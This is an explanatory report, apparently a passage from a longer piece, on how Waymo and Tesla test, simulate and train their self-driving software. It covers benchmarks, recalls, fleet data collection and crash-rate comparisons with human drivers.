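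In one case NIEON did slightly worse than the original human, who had been driving just under the speed limit. Waymo's software drove at the limit, and the model started at that speed with no time to slow down. The comparison therefore can't show whether an attentive person would have approached more cautiously and avoided the emergency. It is also small, with only two crashes that Waymo's software avoided and the model did not. Because NIEON removed 84% of the risk, most of the improvement over the original drivers in these emergencies required only an alert human's reactions and how Waymo's software drove before the emergency.

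Waymo released this comparison in 2022, and the engineering body SAE International published it in April 2026 as Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026). Waymo's results in the 2022 version came from the fatal-crash study, which had tested the software of February 2021, and the 2026 version has the same figures. The 93% therefore appears to apply to software that was five years old when SAE published the comparison. That software came well before the World Model and probably before much of the training system that Waymo described in 2025.

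### Thirteen thousand emergencies

Waymo also uses NIEON to decide whether new software is good enough to release. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo tested its software before driverless service began in San Francisco and central Phoenix. The tests covered more than 13,000 scenarios, nearly half of them involving pedestrians or cyclists.

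The scenarios came from crash databases, recordings of human drivers and Waymo's own road testing. For many, staff acted out a scene on a closed track while a Waymo vehicle recorded it, and engineers then changed speeds and positions in simulation to create an emergency. In one, a person jumps from the back of a double-parked delivery truck. Unlike the fatal-crash study, this method gives the software real sensor data to interpret. For scenes too dangerous or impractical to stage, engineers generated the sensor data as well.

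Kusano and colleagues sorted the scenarios into 35 groups. To pass, the software had to have no more collisions than NIEON in each group, and no more collisions likely to cause serious injury. Judging each group separately prevents good results with cars from offsetting bad results with pedestrians. The software passed, though the paper does not give its scores. Waymo chooses how quickly NIEON responds, and sets a stricter standard for pedestrians and cyclists than for vehicles.

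Because the NIEON benchmark changes with the software, it can hide a change for the worse. In one case, a new release braked earlier and harder for some crossing pedestrians, where the previous one had braked lightly and passed close by. The new release had more simulated collisions. But NIEON inherits the software's approach, so its results changed too, and measured against NIEON the new release had only one extra collision. Kusano and colleagues judged the new behavior more cautious and made no further changes, and they may well have been right.

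Waymo also checked whether its scenarios covered real driving. It reviewed 419 incidents from road testing in which a safety driver had taken over and a simulation predicted a collision initiated by someone else. The existing scenarios did not cover 106 of them, or 25%, so the team added more. Nearly half of the missing cases involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unfamiliar ways. Covering three-quarters of the incidents is decent for a library that engineers had largely designed in advance, though the ones it missed happened on fairly ordinary streets.

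### When a safety driver takes over

Simulations of takeovers, when a safety driver takes control from the software, start from a real situation that the software was already handling. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, studied 6.1 million miles driven in the Phoenix area in 2019 with a safety driver at the wheel, plus 65,000 driverless miles from 2019 and 2020. For each takeover, the researchers simulated what the software would have done over the next few seconds.

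Waymo ran the recorded sensor data through the same software version that had been running in the car. If the simulated car's path then overlapped with another road user's recorded path, Waymo replaced that person's recording with a model of how they would have reacted. Other road users could therefore respond to the Waymo car, unlike in the fatal-crash study.

More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact. The rest led to 29 simulated contacts. Another 18 contacts happened on the road, and none of the 47 was likely to cause severe injuries. Five of the eight worst were simulated, so counting only the contacts on the road would have missed them.

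Schwall and colleagues attributed nearly all the contacts to mistakes by other people, including all eight of the worst. But the software may have contributed to a few. In four simulations, the Waymo car slowed and signaled for a right turn, then turned into a car trying to pass it on the right. On the road, the safety drivers had avoided all four collisions.

Nobody can check what would have happened if the human driver had not taken over, and the simulated result can depend on a guess about how another driver would have reacted. Late one night, a Waymo car met a vehicle coming the wrong way in its lane. In simulation, the Waymo car stopped and the other vehicle hit it at 29 mph, because Schwall and colleagues assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to react. If that driver had swerved, there might have been no collision. Simulation can also miss collisions if a simulated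 driver brakes in time when the real, inattentive driver would not have.

### Has Waymo tested the simulator?

A direct test runs the same software through the same scene in reality and in simulation, then compares the outcomes. Waymo does this on a test track before it starts driverless service in a new area. Kusano and colleagues described about 70 scenarios with soft dummies in place of pedestrians and cyclists. The software stays in control even if there is a collision.

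To pass, the simulator must produce at least as many collisions as the track tests do. In most runs, the simulated car must also be level with or ahead of the real one, meaning it has slowed no more than the real car did. Kusano and colleagues concluded that the simulator was conservative, tending to overstate collisions, but they did not publish the counts.

These criteria protect against a simulator that is generally too optimistic, but they don't require it to get each case right. If the real car hit three dummies and the simulated car hit three different ones, the collision counts would match even though six predictions were wrong. The track tests also use dummies rather than moving cars, so they can't check the left-turn crashes that caused all four of the software's partial failures in Chandler.

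Waymo has published a check of how repeatable its simulation results are. When Kusano and colleagues ran the same software about ten times, its collision score in a group of scenarios rarely changed by more than 1.5% of the scenarios. This consistency is useful for comparing releases, but consistent results can still be wrong. Scanlon and colleagues also wrote that Waymo had validated its simulated sensors against recordings from real ones, again without giving error rates.

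The public evidence on how Waymo's software performs in reconstructed crashes is detailed. But the evidence that the simulator predicts real outcomes is mainly a description of the tests and Waymo's own statement that the simulator passed them.

### Failures on real roads

Waymo's recalls are a different kind of check, because they include mistakes that would not be expected from human crash records. In May 2025 the company recalled about 1,200 cars whose software could drive them into gates, chains and similar barriers. Other recalls concerned poles and the misjudged movement of a towed vehicle, according to Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026). In 2020, Schwall and colleagues had found no collisions with fixed objects, real or simulated, and called this evidence that the system could navigate its domain very reliably. Their finding was fair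 evidence about 6.1 million miles in greater Phoenix, but it did not show that the cars would avoid every gate and pole they met later.

Waymo cars kept illegally passing school buses after Waymo thought it had fixed the problem. Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. BGR reported in *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* that the Austin school district had listed 19 cases in which Waymo cars illegally passed one, at least five of them after a software update. In one case, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Waymo issued a recall in December 2025. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, NHTSA began investigating in November 2026 whether the remedy had worked, and most of the violations had happened after Waymo said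 it was in place.

Waymo's handling of freeway construction zones followed a similar pattern. *Waymo is recalling almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones*, by Jacobs, traces the problem to an incident on 11 April 2026 and five more in Phoenix on 19 April. Waymo then restricted some freeway driving, but on 18 May seven of its cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to the June recall notice, quoted in CBS News's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, the software could fail to recognize a construction zone or could drive into one by "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards".

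Waymo made changes and returned to the freeways. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety", as CBS News reported in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo paused driverless freeway trips elsewhere too.

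Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, covering 4,488 vehicles, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. One concerned 11 closed-lane incidents since the start of October, none of which caused a collision or injury. The other followed a crash in May at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. A Waymo car stopped when an officer signaled, but passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer, and it moved forward and hit another vehicle. The Straits Times reported that Waymo had finished updating the software for hand signals on 6 November but was still working on a remedy for closed lanes.

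The studies in Chandler and San Francisco left out freeways, so the freeway incidents do not contradict them. But the fatal-crash study and the collision avoidance tests both scored collisions and injuries, so a car that drove through a closed lane or past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone would not have failed. Both also looked mainly at dangerous situations that humans create. Kusano and colleagues left the software's own failures to other parts of Waymo's testing, such as hazard analysis and simulations based on recorded driving. The repeated violations suggest that those tests missed something, or that Waymo released fixes without testing them enough.

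Shared software makes such gaps more serious because many cars can make the same mistake. When one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next may get it right, but seven Waymo cars made that mistake on the same day.

### The child in Santa Monica

In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. According to Waymo's account in Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall*, the car detected the child immediately and slowed from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo called this a "significant reduction in impact speed and severity" compared with what an attentive human would have managed.

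The claim is plausible, because at that distance a small difference in response time can greatly change the impact speed. At NIEON's maximum braking, slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes about three meters. A driver who started braking 0.4 seconds later would have covered those three meters at full speed and hit the child at 17 mph. This also makes the comparison sensitive to a few tenths of a second in the modeled human's response time.

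The comparison with a human driver also depends on how fast that driver was approaching. If Waymo's model works as NIEON does in the published studies, the simulated driver, like the Waymo, was going 17 mph when the child appeared. A careful person might have seen the school and the double-parked SUV and been driving more slowly. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents, are both examining the collision.

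Waymo could also test its simulator against this collision. The 2022 scenarios included pedestrians stepping out from behind double-parked vehicles, and the real impact speed in this collision is known. Waymo could run the same software through a simulation of the street and publish how close the simulated impact speed comes to 6 mph. It could do the same for its other driverless crashes, including those where the simulated result is wrong.

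## How does Tesla turn customers' driving into training data?

Tesla's fleet captures far more video than its engineers could store, whereas Waymo's engineers can turn one recorded swerve into a thousand simulated ones.

TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021) reports on a talk by Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's AI work. Karpathy described a training set of one million ten-second videos that took up 1.5 petabytes, or about 1.5 gigabytes per clip. If Tesla's US fleet averages 30 mph over its 30 billion miles a year, storing all its video at that quality would take about 1,500 petabytes a day. The million clips total less than 2,800 hours, as much driving as the fleet now does in about a minute and a half.

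### From the road to the training set

Suppose a customer is driving by hand behind a pickup when a ladder slides off its roof, and the customer brakes hard and steers around it. Tesla gets the video only if a trigger fires. A trigger is a small program in the car that saves video when it detects a particular condition, such as hard braking, a driver taking over from the software, or a difference between what the driver did and what the software would have done.

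In 2021 Tesla had more than 200 triggers (221, according to the newsletter Dynamically Typed). Some fired when detections from two cameras conflicted, or when the cameras' detections conflicted with those from the radar that Tesla was then phasing out. Others detected tunnels or vehicles carrying things on top, and the vehicle trigger might have caught the ladder. Engineers had to think of each trigger, and Karpathy did not see how to automate this because it takes a person to guess that a network will do poorly at a tunnel exit.

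Ashok Elluswamy, who now leads Tesla's AI team, described two further methods in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), a talk at a computer vision conference. Tesla uses small neural networks to find specific scenarios, and it constantly compares its driving model's predictions with what happened. That comparison could catch the ladder even if nobody at Tesla had thought to search for ladders.

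Tesla then labels the clips, which in 2021 meant marking every vehicle, person and object with its position and speed. A car has to estimate these from what it has seen so far, but Tesla's servers could run the clip backward as well as forward and use much larger networks. Tesla used radar as a check, and human reviewers corrected the remaining errors. When a truck dumped snow in front of one car's cameras and the network lost track of the vehicle ahead, Tesla's engineers collected similar clips from the fleet. They labeled 10,000 of them within a week, which they said would have taken several months by hand.

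Tesla has since replaced part of that system with an end-to-end network, which takes in raw video and produces steering and acceleration directly. The most important label is now whatever the driver did, which the car records automatically. From the ladder clip, the network should learn to brake and steer as the customer did. The network can still report objects, traffic lights and road edges, but mainly to help engineers train it and find faults.

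Engineers also have to choose a balanced set of clips, since a random sample would be mostly uneventful highway driving. Balance matters because the video contains many details that could mislead the network. According to Elluswamy, 30 seconds of video from all the cameras amounts to about two billion tokens, or small pieces of data, from which the network must produce just two, one for steering and one for acceleration. In a later talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), Elluswamy gave the example of a network that brakes because tree branches are shaking. If branches moved in the only ladder clip, a network could learn to brake for them instead of the ladder. A hundred ladder clips from different streets would make that much less likely.

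Tesla has publicly given few numbers about its current system. Karpathy gave the number of clips, the storage they needed and the months spent on the triggers, but Elluswamy told the 2026 audience that there were many ways to get interesting data and that he did not want to bore them with the details.

### What ordinary driving teaches

Customers still do most of the fleet's driving themselves. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of safety evidence for European regulators, lists 25 billion miles of manual driving in North America in 2025 for cars with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. It lists 1.9 billion miles for FSD (Supervised) on Tesla's newer computer, Hardware 4.

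Manual driving is a good source of judgments that are hard to write down as rules. Elluswamy's favorite example is a large puddle on a two-way road. A driver who can see that nothing is coming will go around it in the oncoming lane, but a programmer would have to weigh driving through the puddle against entering that lane, at every speed and in all kinds of visibility. In other clips, one Tesla waits for the last of some chickens to cross the road, and another reverses and goes around geese that are standing still.

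On the dashboard, Tesla describes the network as imitating "high quality and safe driving from humans". Some customers speed, tailgate and look at their phones, so Tesla has to separate good driving from bad before training the network. Tesla does not explain on the dashboard how it does this, and a mistake at this stage would be hard for outsiders to notice.

Recordings of good drivers also contain few examples of recovering from bad positions, because good drivers seldom get into them.

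### Why small errors grow

The drift that weakens imitation learning can be put in numbers. Suppose the software makes ten decisions a second and, in familiar situations, gets one in 10,000 wrong. Call that error rate ε and the number of decisions in the drive T. In the worst case, a mistake takes the car somewhere the software has no examples to follow, and every later decision is wrong too. A first mistake at the start of the drive then costs T wrong decisions, a first mistake one step later costs T − 1, and so on. The chance that the first mistake falls on any particular step is at most ε, so

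expected wrong decisions ≤ ε × [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = εT(T + 1)/2

In a one-minute drive, T is 600 and the limit is about 18 wrong decisions. Doubling the drive to two minutes quadruples the limit on expected errors, to about 72. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that errors in imitation learning can grow with the square of the task's length.

If the software can always return to normal driving within a second, each mistake results in at most ten wrong decisions. The limit is then 0.6 for the one-minute drive and 1.2 for the two-minute drive. The software is no more accurate in familiar situations than before, but its errors no longer compound. Actual driving falls between these cases, because people drift within their lanes and correct themselves, and the network can learn from those corrections.

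In 2011 Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell published a remedy called DAgger. The software drives, an expert says what they would have done in each situation it reaches, and engineers add those answers to the training data and repeat the process. The new examples therefore include situations that the software's mistakes led to.

Closed-loop training can do something similar without an expert at every step. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) trained driving software inside a simulator built from recordings of real drives. Because the software's actions moved the simulated car, it practiced in the positions it was likely to get into.

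### Interventions

Customers who use FSD (Supervised) provide a rough version of DAgger's corrections. When the software drives into a situation and the customer takes over, the recording shows how a human got out of it. Recordings of manual driving rarely show this.

DAgger's expert gives the correct action for every moment of the drive, though, while a customer steps in only occasionally, and usually after the software has already made a mistake. A network that copied the whole clip would learn the mistake along with the recovery. Customers also take over for reasons unrelated to safety, perhaps because the car is about to miss a turn or has picked a parking space they don't like. And they don't step in when they fail to notice a mistake, such as the car passing too close to a cyclist.

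Tesla has shown how it uses a driver's intervention to test software. In an example from Elluswamy's 2026 talk, a car came rather close to someone walking a dog at night, and the driver took over. Engineers later ran newer software in a simulation of the same scene and found that it left more room.

Less detail is available about how interventions change the training itself. In 2021, Elluswamy described them as one of the outcomes that a planning network could learn to avoid. More recently, in the release notes included in Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14.3 rolls out with MLIR rewrite, 20% faster reactions*, Tesla credits better handling of complicated traffic lights to reinforcement learning on hard examples from the fleet. Tesla does not say in the notes how many of those examples began with a driver taking over, or how it scored them.

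Interventions also help measure how well the software drives. Customers drive more than 40 million miles a day with FSD (Supervised), so a fault that makes them take over once in 100,000 miles would show up about 400 times a day if every car had it. In November 2026, Tesla said that version 15 of the software had improved the rate of "critical" interventions 25-fold. According to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026), Tesla engineer Phil Duan added that the difference was hard to notice on a single drive and appeared only over millions of miles. Few other companies could attempt such a measurement with customers' cars. But Tesla has not said what makes an intervention critical, so outsiders can't check the figure.

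### Crashes and close calls

A recording of a crash shows a dangerous situation in full, but the driver's response is often a bad example for the network to copy. Close calls are better training examples when the driver avoided a crash by responding sensibly. For crashes, engineers need another source for the correct response, such as reinforcement learning in a simulator.

Elluswamy argued that a network trained on many rare events can learn to recognize danger early. In one highway clip, a car ahead loses control, spins into a barrier and bounces back into the Tesla's lane. The software started braking at about 4 meters per second squared, firmly but well short of an emergency stop, while the other car was still moving away from the lane. Software that only projected the other car's current direction would not have predicted a need to slow down. The clip is impressive, but Tesla chose it,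 so it doesn't show how often the software reacts this well.

Tesla detects many serious events. Its European dashboard counts automatic emergency braking activations and impacts that almost set off an airbag. It also includes a video of training clips showing critical situations that most people would never encounter in a lifetime of driving. But the dashboard uses its counts for safety statistics and does not show what share of the events ends up in training. The counts may also miss some close calls. If a child steps off the curb and then steps back while the driver is looking elsewhere, nobody brakes and nothing hits the car.

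### Shadow mode

Tesla can also test software in a customer's car without letting it drive. In shadow mode, a network makes predictions from the camera video while the customer or an older version of the software controls the car.

Most of what Tesla has said about shadow mode dates from 2019 to 2021. *Sure about that?*, a post on the Tesla Motors Club forum, describes an example Karpathy gave in 2019. A network predicts that a car in the next lane will cut in, and a program checks about three seconds later whether it did. Each wrong prediction identifies a clip worth examining, without anyone having to label it. According to NVIDIA, which made the processors Tesla used for training, engineers gathered the logged mistakes into a set of difficult and varied scenes. Karpathy's team went through seven rounds of this process in 2021 while it was replacing radar with cameras.

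Shadow mode is very good for testing predictions like these, because the car soon records what happened. It is much less informative about driving decisions, where it has the weaknesses of an open-loop test. If the software would have changed lanes but the customer didn't, the recording can't show what the lane change would have led to. Shadow mode also doesn't reveal compounding errors, because the customer's driving determines where the car goes.

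In 2025, Elluswamy described comparing predictions with outcomes, which sounds like a continuation of this method. He did not say how many cars do this, or whether the full driving network runs this way while people drive manually.

### An event seen once in 10 million miles

If a car meets a certain kind of event once in 10 million miles on average, Tesla's 1.9 billion miles with FSD (Supervised) in 2025 would have included about 190 such events, and the 25 billion manual miles about 2,500. Waymo's fleet would meet about 21 a year if it drives 4 million miles a week.

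The FSD figure is probably too low for Tesla as a whole because the dashboard covers only North American cars with Hardware 4. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD (Supervised) fleet passes 8.4 billion cumulative miles* (2026) gives a total of 4.25 billion miles for 2025, enough for about 425 sightings. The number of sightings also depends on the type of road. About 63% of the dashboard's FSD miles were on highways, compared with 46% of its manual miles, and only 82 million FSD miles were on minor local streets. If the event happens once in 10 million miles on those streets and nowhere else, the dashboard's FSD miles would contain about eight sightings and its manual miles about 280.

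A car's encounter with a rare event can become training data only if the trigger recognizes the event, which is difficult because such events are so rare. Over 25 billion miles, a trigger that wrongly fires once every 10,000 miles would collect 2.5 million useless clips and at most 2,500 useful ones. A stricter trigger would collect fewer useless clips but miss more of the real events.

The clip then has to show the event clearly, and either the driver must have done something worth copying or engineers must work out a better response. If the trigger catches one event in five, and one in five of those clips is usable, the 2,500 sightings yield 100 usable clips. These fractions are illustrative, but some loss is unavoidable. Waymo has the sensor recordings from its own cars, so it could in principle study all 21 of its sightings and simulate thousands of variations of each. Tesla's original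 advantage of about 120 to 1 would then fall to about 5 to 1, before counting Waymo's variations.

Tesla's scale matters more for rarer events. Something that happens once in a billion miles would occur about 25 times a year in Teslas driven manually, but only once in almost five years in Waymo's fleet. Until then, Waymo's engineers would have to imagine it, find it in someone else's video or hope that a generative model produces it.

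### The neural world simulator

Tesla also has a simulator for generating more examples of the events it finds. Elluswamy presented it in October 2025 as a neural network that generates video for all eight of the car's camera views at once. Like Waymo's World Model, it responds to the car's actions, so engineers can connect it to the driving network for closed-loop simulation.

Both networks can learn from the same recordings, but the driving network should imitate only good driving. The simulator only needs to learn what follows from an action, so a clumsy lane change is as useful for training it as a careful one. Tesla can therefore train the simulator on a great deal of driving that it would not want its cars to copy.

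Elluswamy showed how engineers rerun old failures with new software. In an earlier drive, a Tesla had gone too close to a pedestrian who came out from behind a car. When engineers reran the scene, the newer software began moving over as soon as the pedestrian appeared. Engineers can also change a recording, and in one example they made a vehicle that had stayed in its lane cut across the Tesla's path. With somewhat less computing per frame, the simulator ran almost in real time, and a person drove in it for six minutes.

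He also proposed using the simulator for reinforcement learning, in which the software would drive for long periods and learn to avoid collisions. Tesla's later release notes confirm that it uses reinforcement learning in training, but not how much of it takes place in generated video. In November 2026, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called the company's world model "critical for synthetic data generation", according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Unsupervised FSD future likely to bring Starlink to every model*. Tesla therefore relies on simulated driving as well as customers' recordings.

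Like Waymo's demonstrations, Tesla's don't show how often software behaves the same way in generated video as on the road, and Tesla's talks include no error rates. In the example with the vehicle cutting across, Elluswamy pointed out that all the other vehicles kept moving as they had in the original. This helps isolate the effect of one change, but drivers near a sudden swerve would often brake or swerve themselves. A simulator trained on the fleet's recordings may also be least accurate for the rarest events, because the recordings contain so few of them.

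### Musk's ten billion miles

Tesla argues for scale because nobody can stage enough of the odd combinations of events that occur on real roads, and it says a large network trained on enough of them will cope with new ones. In 2026, Elluswamy supported this by saying that Tesla first released its software in China with no Chinese training data, and he showed it reversing along narrow mountain roads to let others pass. If the software can handle unfamiliar countries this well, that supports Tesla's claim that it has learned something general about driving. It also suggests that a company might not need to see every kind of road or event, which makes the number of miles less decisive.

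In January 2026, after Nvidia announced plans to supply self-driving software to carmakers, Musk wrote on X that "roughly 10 billion miles of training data is needed to achieve safe unsupervised self ..." CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026) quoted the post and noted that customers had driven nearly 6 billion miles with FSD by the end of September 2025. According to TeslaMagz, Musk had earlier given about 6 billion miles as the threshold for broad regulatory approval.

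The fleet passed 10 billion miles within a few months. Carscoops reported 10.03 billion, including 3.7 billion in cities, and noted that customers still had no unsupervised version. Musk said in April that customers would "probably" get unsupervised driving in the last quarter of 2026, but in October Tesla moved the date to the second quarter of 2027. According to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*, owners would even then have to add their cars to Tesla's managed robotaxi fleet, and the cars would drive themselves only where that service already operates. Musk said in November that trials could begin in December. The fleet's total reached 18 billion miles in November, and version 15, which Tesla began releasing that month, still requires the driver to watch the road.

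This was a poor result if Musk's post is read as a forecast, but it doesn't quite refute the post, because he wrote that the miles were needed, not that they would be enough. Tesla also began driverless robotaxi rides in Austin the same month, before its customers had reached 10 billion miles, though only in a small area.

A larger problem is that Musk did not say which miles count. News reports compared his figure with Tesla's counter of FSD miles, but manual driving also produces training data. Musk said in 2019 that the network learned both when Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, was on and when it was off, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day Video & Dozens Of Quotes* (2019). Tesla's North American customers drove about 21 billion manual miles in cars with active safety features in 2024 alone. If those miles count, the fleet had passed the threshold more than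 a year before Musk announced it. If only the clips that Tesla actually trains on count, outsiders cannot tell how close the fleet is.

Electrek objected that not all data is equal and doubted that reaching any particular mileage would make Tesla's cars autonomous. Tesla's mileage total, for example, includes miles driven with old software. A driver's intervention in a 2022 version may have corrected a mistake that the current version no longer makes.

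Using data better may also matter more than collecting a few billion more miles of driving. According to the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), the 25-fold improvement in critical interventions came from a new vision encoder, the part of the network that interprets camera images. Tesla trained the encoder on millions of videos from the internet.

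## What does Waymo's driverless crash record show?

Waymo's driverless cars have been in far fewer injury crashes per mile on city streets than human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's own analysis and an independent one both show this, though their estimates of the gap differ, especially in San Francisco. Neither analysis covers freeways or establishes whether the cars are involved in fewer deaths.

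### Waymo's figures

Waymo publishes its comparison with human drivers on its Safety Impact hub web page. The latest release as of late November covers the 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. It came out in late September, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026).

Waymo gives each result as a percentage and as a number of crashes avoided, such as 82% fewer injury crashes, or 841 fewer. Dividing 841 by the unrounded percentage shows that human drivers would have had 1,024 injury crashes over the same distance, and subtracting 841 from that leaves 183 for Waymo.

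| Outcome of crash | Waymo crashes | Expected at human rate | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |

These intervals allow for chance in Waymo's counts but treat the human rates as exact, so they are too narrow. For injury crashes, the main uncertainty is whether 1,024 is the right number to compare with. The serious-injury result also depends on so few crashes that three more would lower the reduction from 95% to 90%. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and lists the severity as unknown if it can't get the report in time.

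The results have been steady. In its previous release, which covered 220 million miles, Waymo (2026) reported reductions of 94%, 82% and 82%.

The reductions vary much more by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. They had seven with pedestrians, compared with an expected 93. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 compared with an expected 169. These make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and the Waymo car is usually the one in front. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that in the more severe rear-end crashes involving driverless cars from several companies, another vehicle hit the driverless car about eight times as often as the driverless car hit another vehicle.

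The airbag data fit the same pattern. In crashes where any vehicle's airbags deployed, the Waymo car's own airbags deployed about one-sixth of the time, compared with about two-thirds for the driver's own car in the human benchmark.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo calculates human crash rates for comparison from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study, used this method for Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles and sorted crashes into 11 types. The hub applies the same method to newer data.

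The benchmark counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles of driving, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo's rate is the number of its own cars that crash per million miles, so the fair comparison is with the rate for crashed vehicles. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would look almost twice as dangerous if it were compared with the rate for crashes.

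Waymo then adjusts the human injury-crash rate for crashes that nobody reports to the police, which NHTSA estimates are 32% of the total. Dividing the rate by the remaining 68% raises it by 47%. Without this adjustment, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be 74%. Waymo does not adjust the airbag or serious-injury benchmarks, so they are probably a little low.

Another adjustment accounts for where the cars drive. Robotaxi riders mostly travel in dense areas, where human crash rates are higher. Waymo divides each city into cells of about half a square mile and gives more weight to the human crash rate in cells where its cars drive most. In data through July 2024, this weighting raised the human rate of airbag crashes by 18% and of injury crashes by 29%, according to Waymo's release notes (2025). If the effect is about as large now, removing both adjustments would leave a 66% reduction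 in injury crashes.

Waymo counts a crash, regardless of fault, if its car was not parked and something touched it. Police data have similar limits, so if a car brakes abruptly and two cars behind it collide without touching it, the first car isn't counted in either dataset.

The June 2025 change to the Standing General Order had little effect on the three main measures, because companies must still report all the crashes that those measures count. But a company no longer has to report a crash with no injuries and no more than $1,000 in damage, unless it was a single-vehicle crash or the company's car did the striking. No human crash data follow the same rule, so the change ended Waymo's comparison with human drivers on all crashes, including minor ones.

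### An independent count

Waymo handles the reporting problem by estimating how many crashes human drivers fail to report. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a paper from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), instead removed the robotaxi crashes that an ordinary driver would not have reported. The IIHS is a research organization funded by US car insurers.

The three researchers began with 1,692 federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They dropped those that happened off public roads or with a human driving, those that weren't really crashes, such as a parking gate's arm hitting a car, and two with incomplete descriptions. For each of the remaining 736, they read the company's description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to police, ignoring the expensive sensors and the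 company name on the car. They always counted a crash if an airbag deployed, but generally didn't if somebody complained of pain and then left the scene.

The researchers answered yes for 80 crashes and maybe for 79. They counted both, for a total of 22%. Of these 159 crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver. Across 50 million miles, that is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, based on 14 crashes. Another seven crashes had injuries of unknown severity. If all seven were counted, Waymo's rate would still be 72% lower.

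The filter greatly lowers Waymo's crash rate. Before the researchers applied it, Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes, or 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate of police-reported crashes. Waymo would match the human rate if 203 of those crashes were reportable, but then the researchers would have wrongly rejected 139 of the 308 they excluded. An error that large is unlikely, because police were involved in 16% of the rejected crashes across all companies. Even if the same share of Waymo's rejected crashes belonged in the count, its rate would still be 44% below the human rate.

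Jang used a language model to apply a similar test to the company reports, which classified 26.8% of crashes as reportable or possibly reportable. If Waymo's total rose in proportion, the reduction would be about 61%.

### Why the cities differ

The overall results hide large differences between cities. The table gives crashes per million miles, with the human injury rates from both analyses in the last two columns.

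| City | Waymo, reportable crashes (IIHS) | Humans, reported crashes (IIHS) | Difference | Human injury crashes (IIHS) | Human injury crashes (Waymo's benchmark) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower | 1.33 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower | 1.73 | 2.49 |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower | 1.27 | 6.71 |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher | 1.42 | 3.25 |

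The Austin result means very little, because it comes from two Waymo crashes in 555,000 miles. That count is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes there than its benchmark.

The San Francisco results are harder to explain. The IIHS study includes 25 Waymo crashes there, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 4% to 58%, yet Waymo's hub shows 90% fewer injury crashes. For injury crashes alone, the IIHS study found a similar reduction, 76%, but this is based on just five Waymo crashes. Waymo also notes that California police records miss many crashes that only damage property, which would make the human crash rate in the IIHS study too low.

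In Phoenix and Los Angeles, Waymo's benchmark injury rate for human drivers is about 1.45 times the IIHS rate, roughly the difference that correcting for unreported crashes would produce on its own. In San Francisco it is 5.3 times as high. Geography probably explains much of the difference that the correction doesn't. The IIHS comparison area includes Oakland and other places around the bay, while Waymo gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars carry the most riders.

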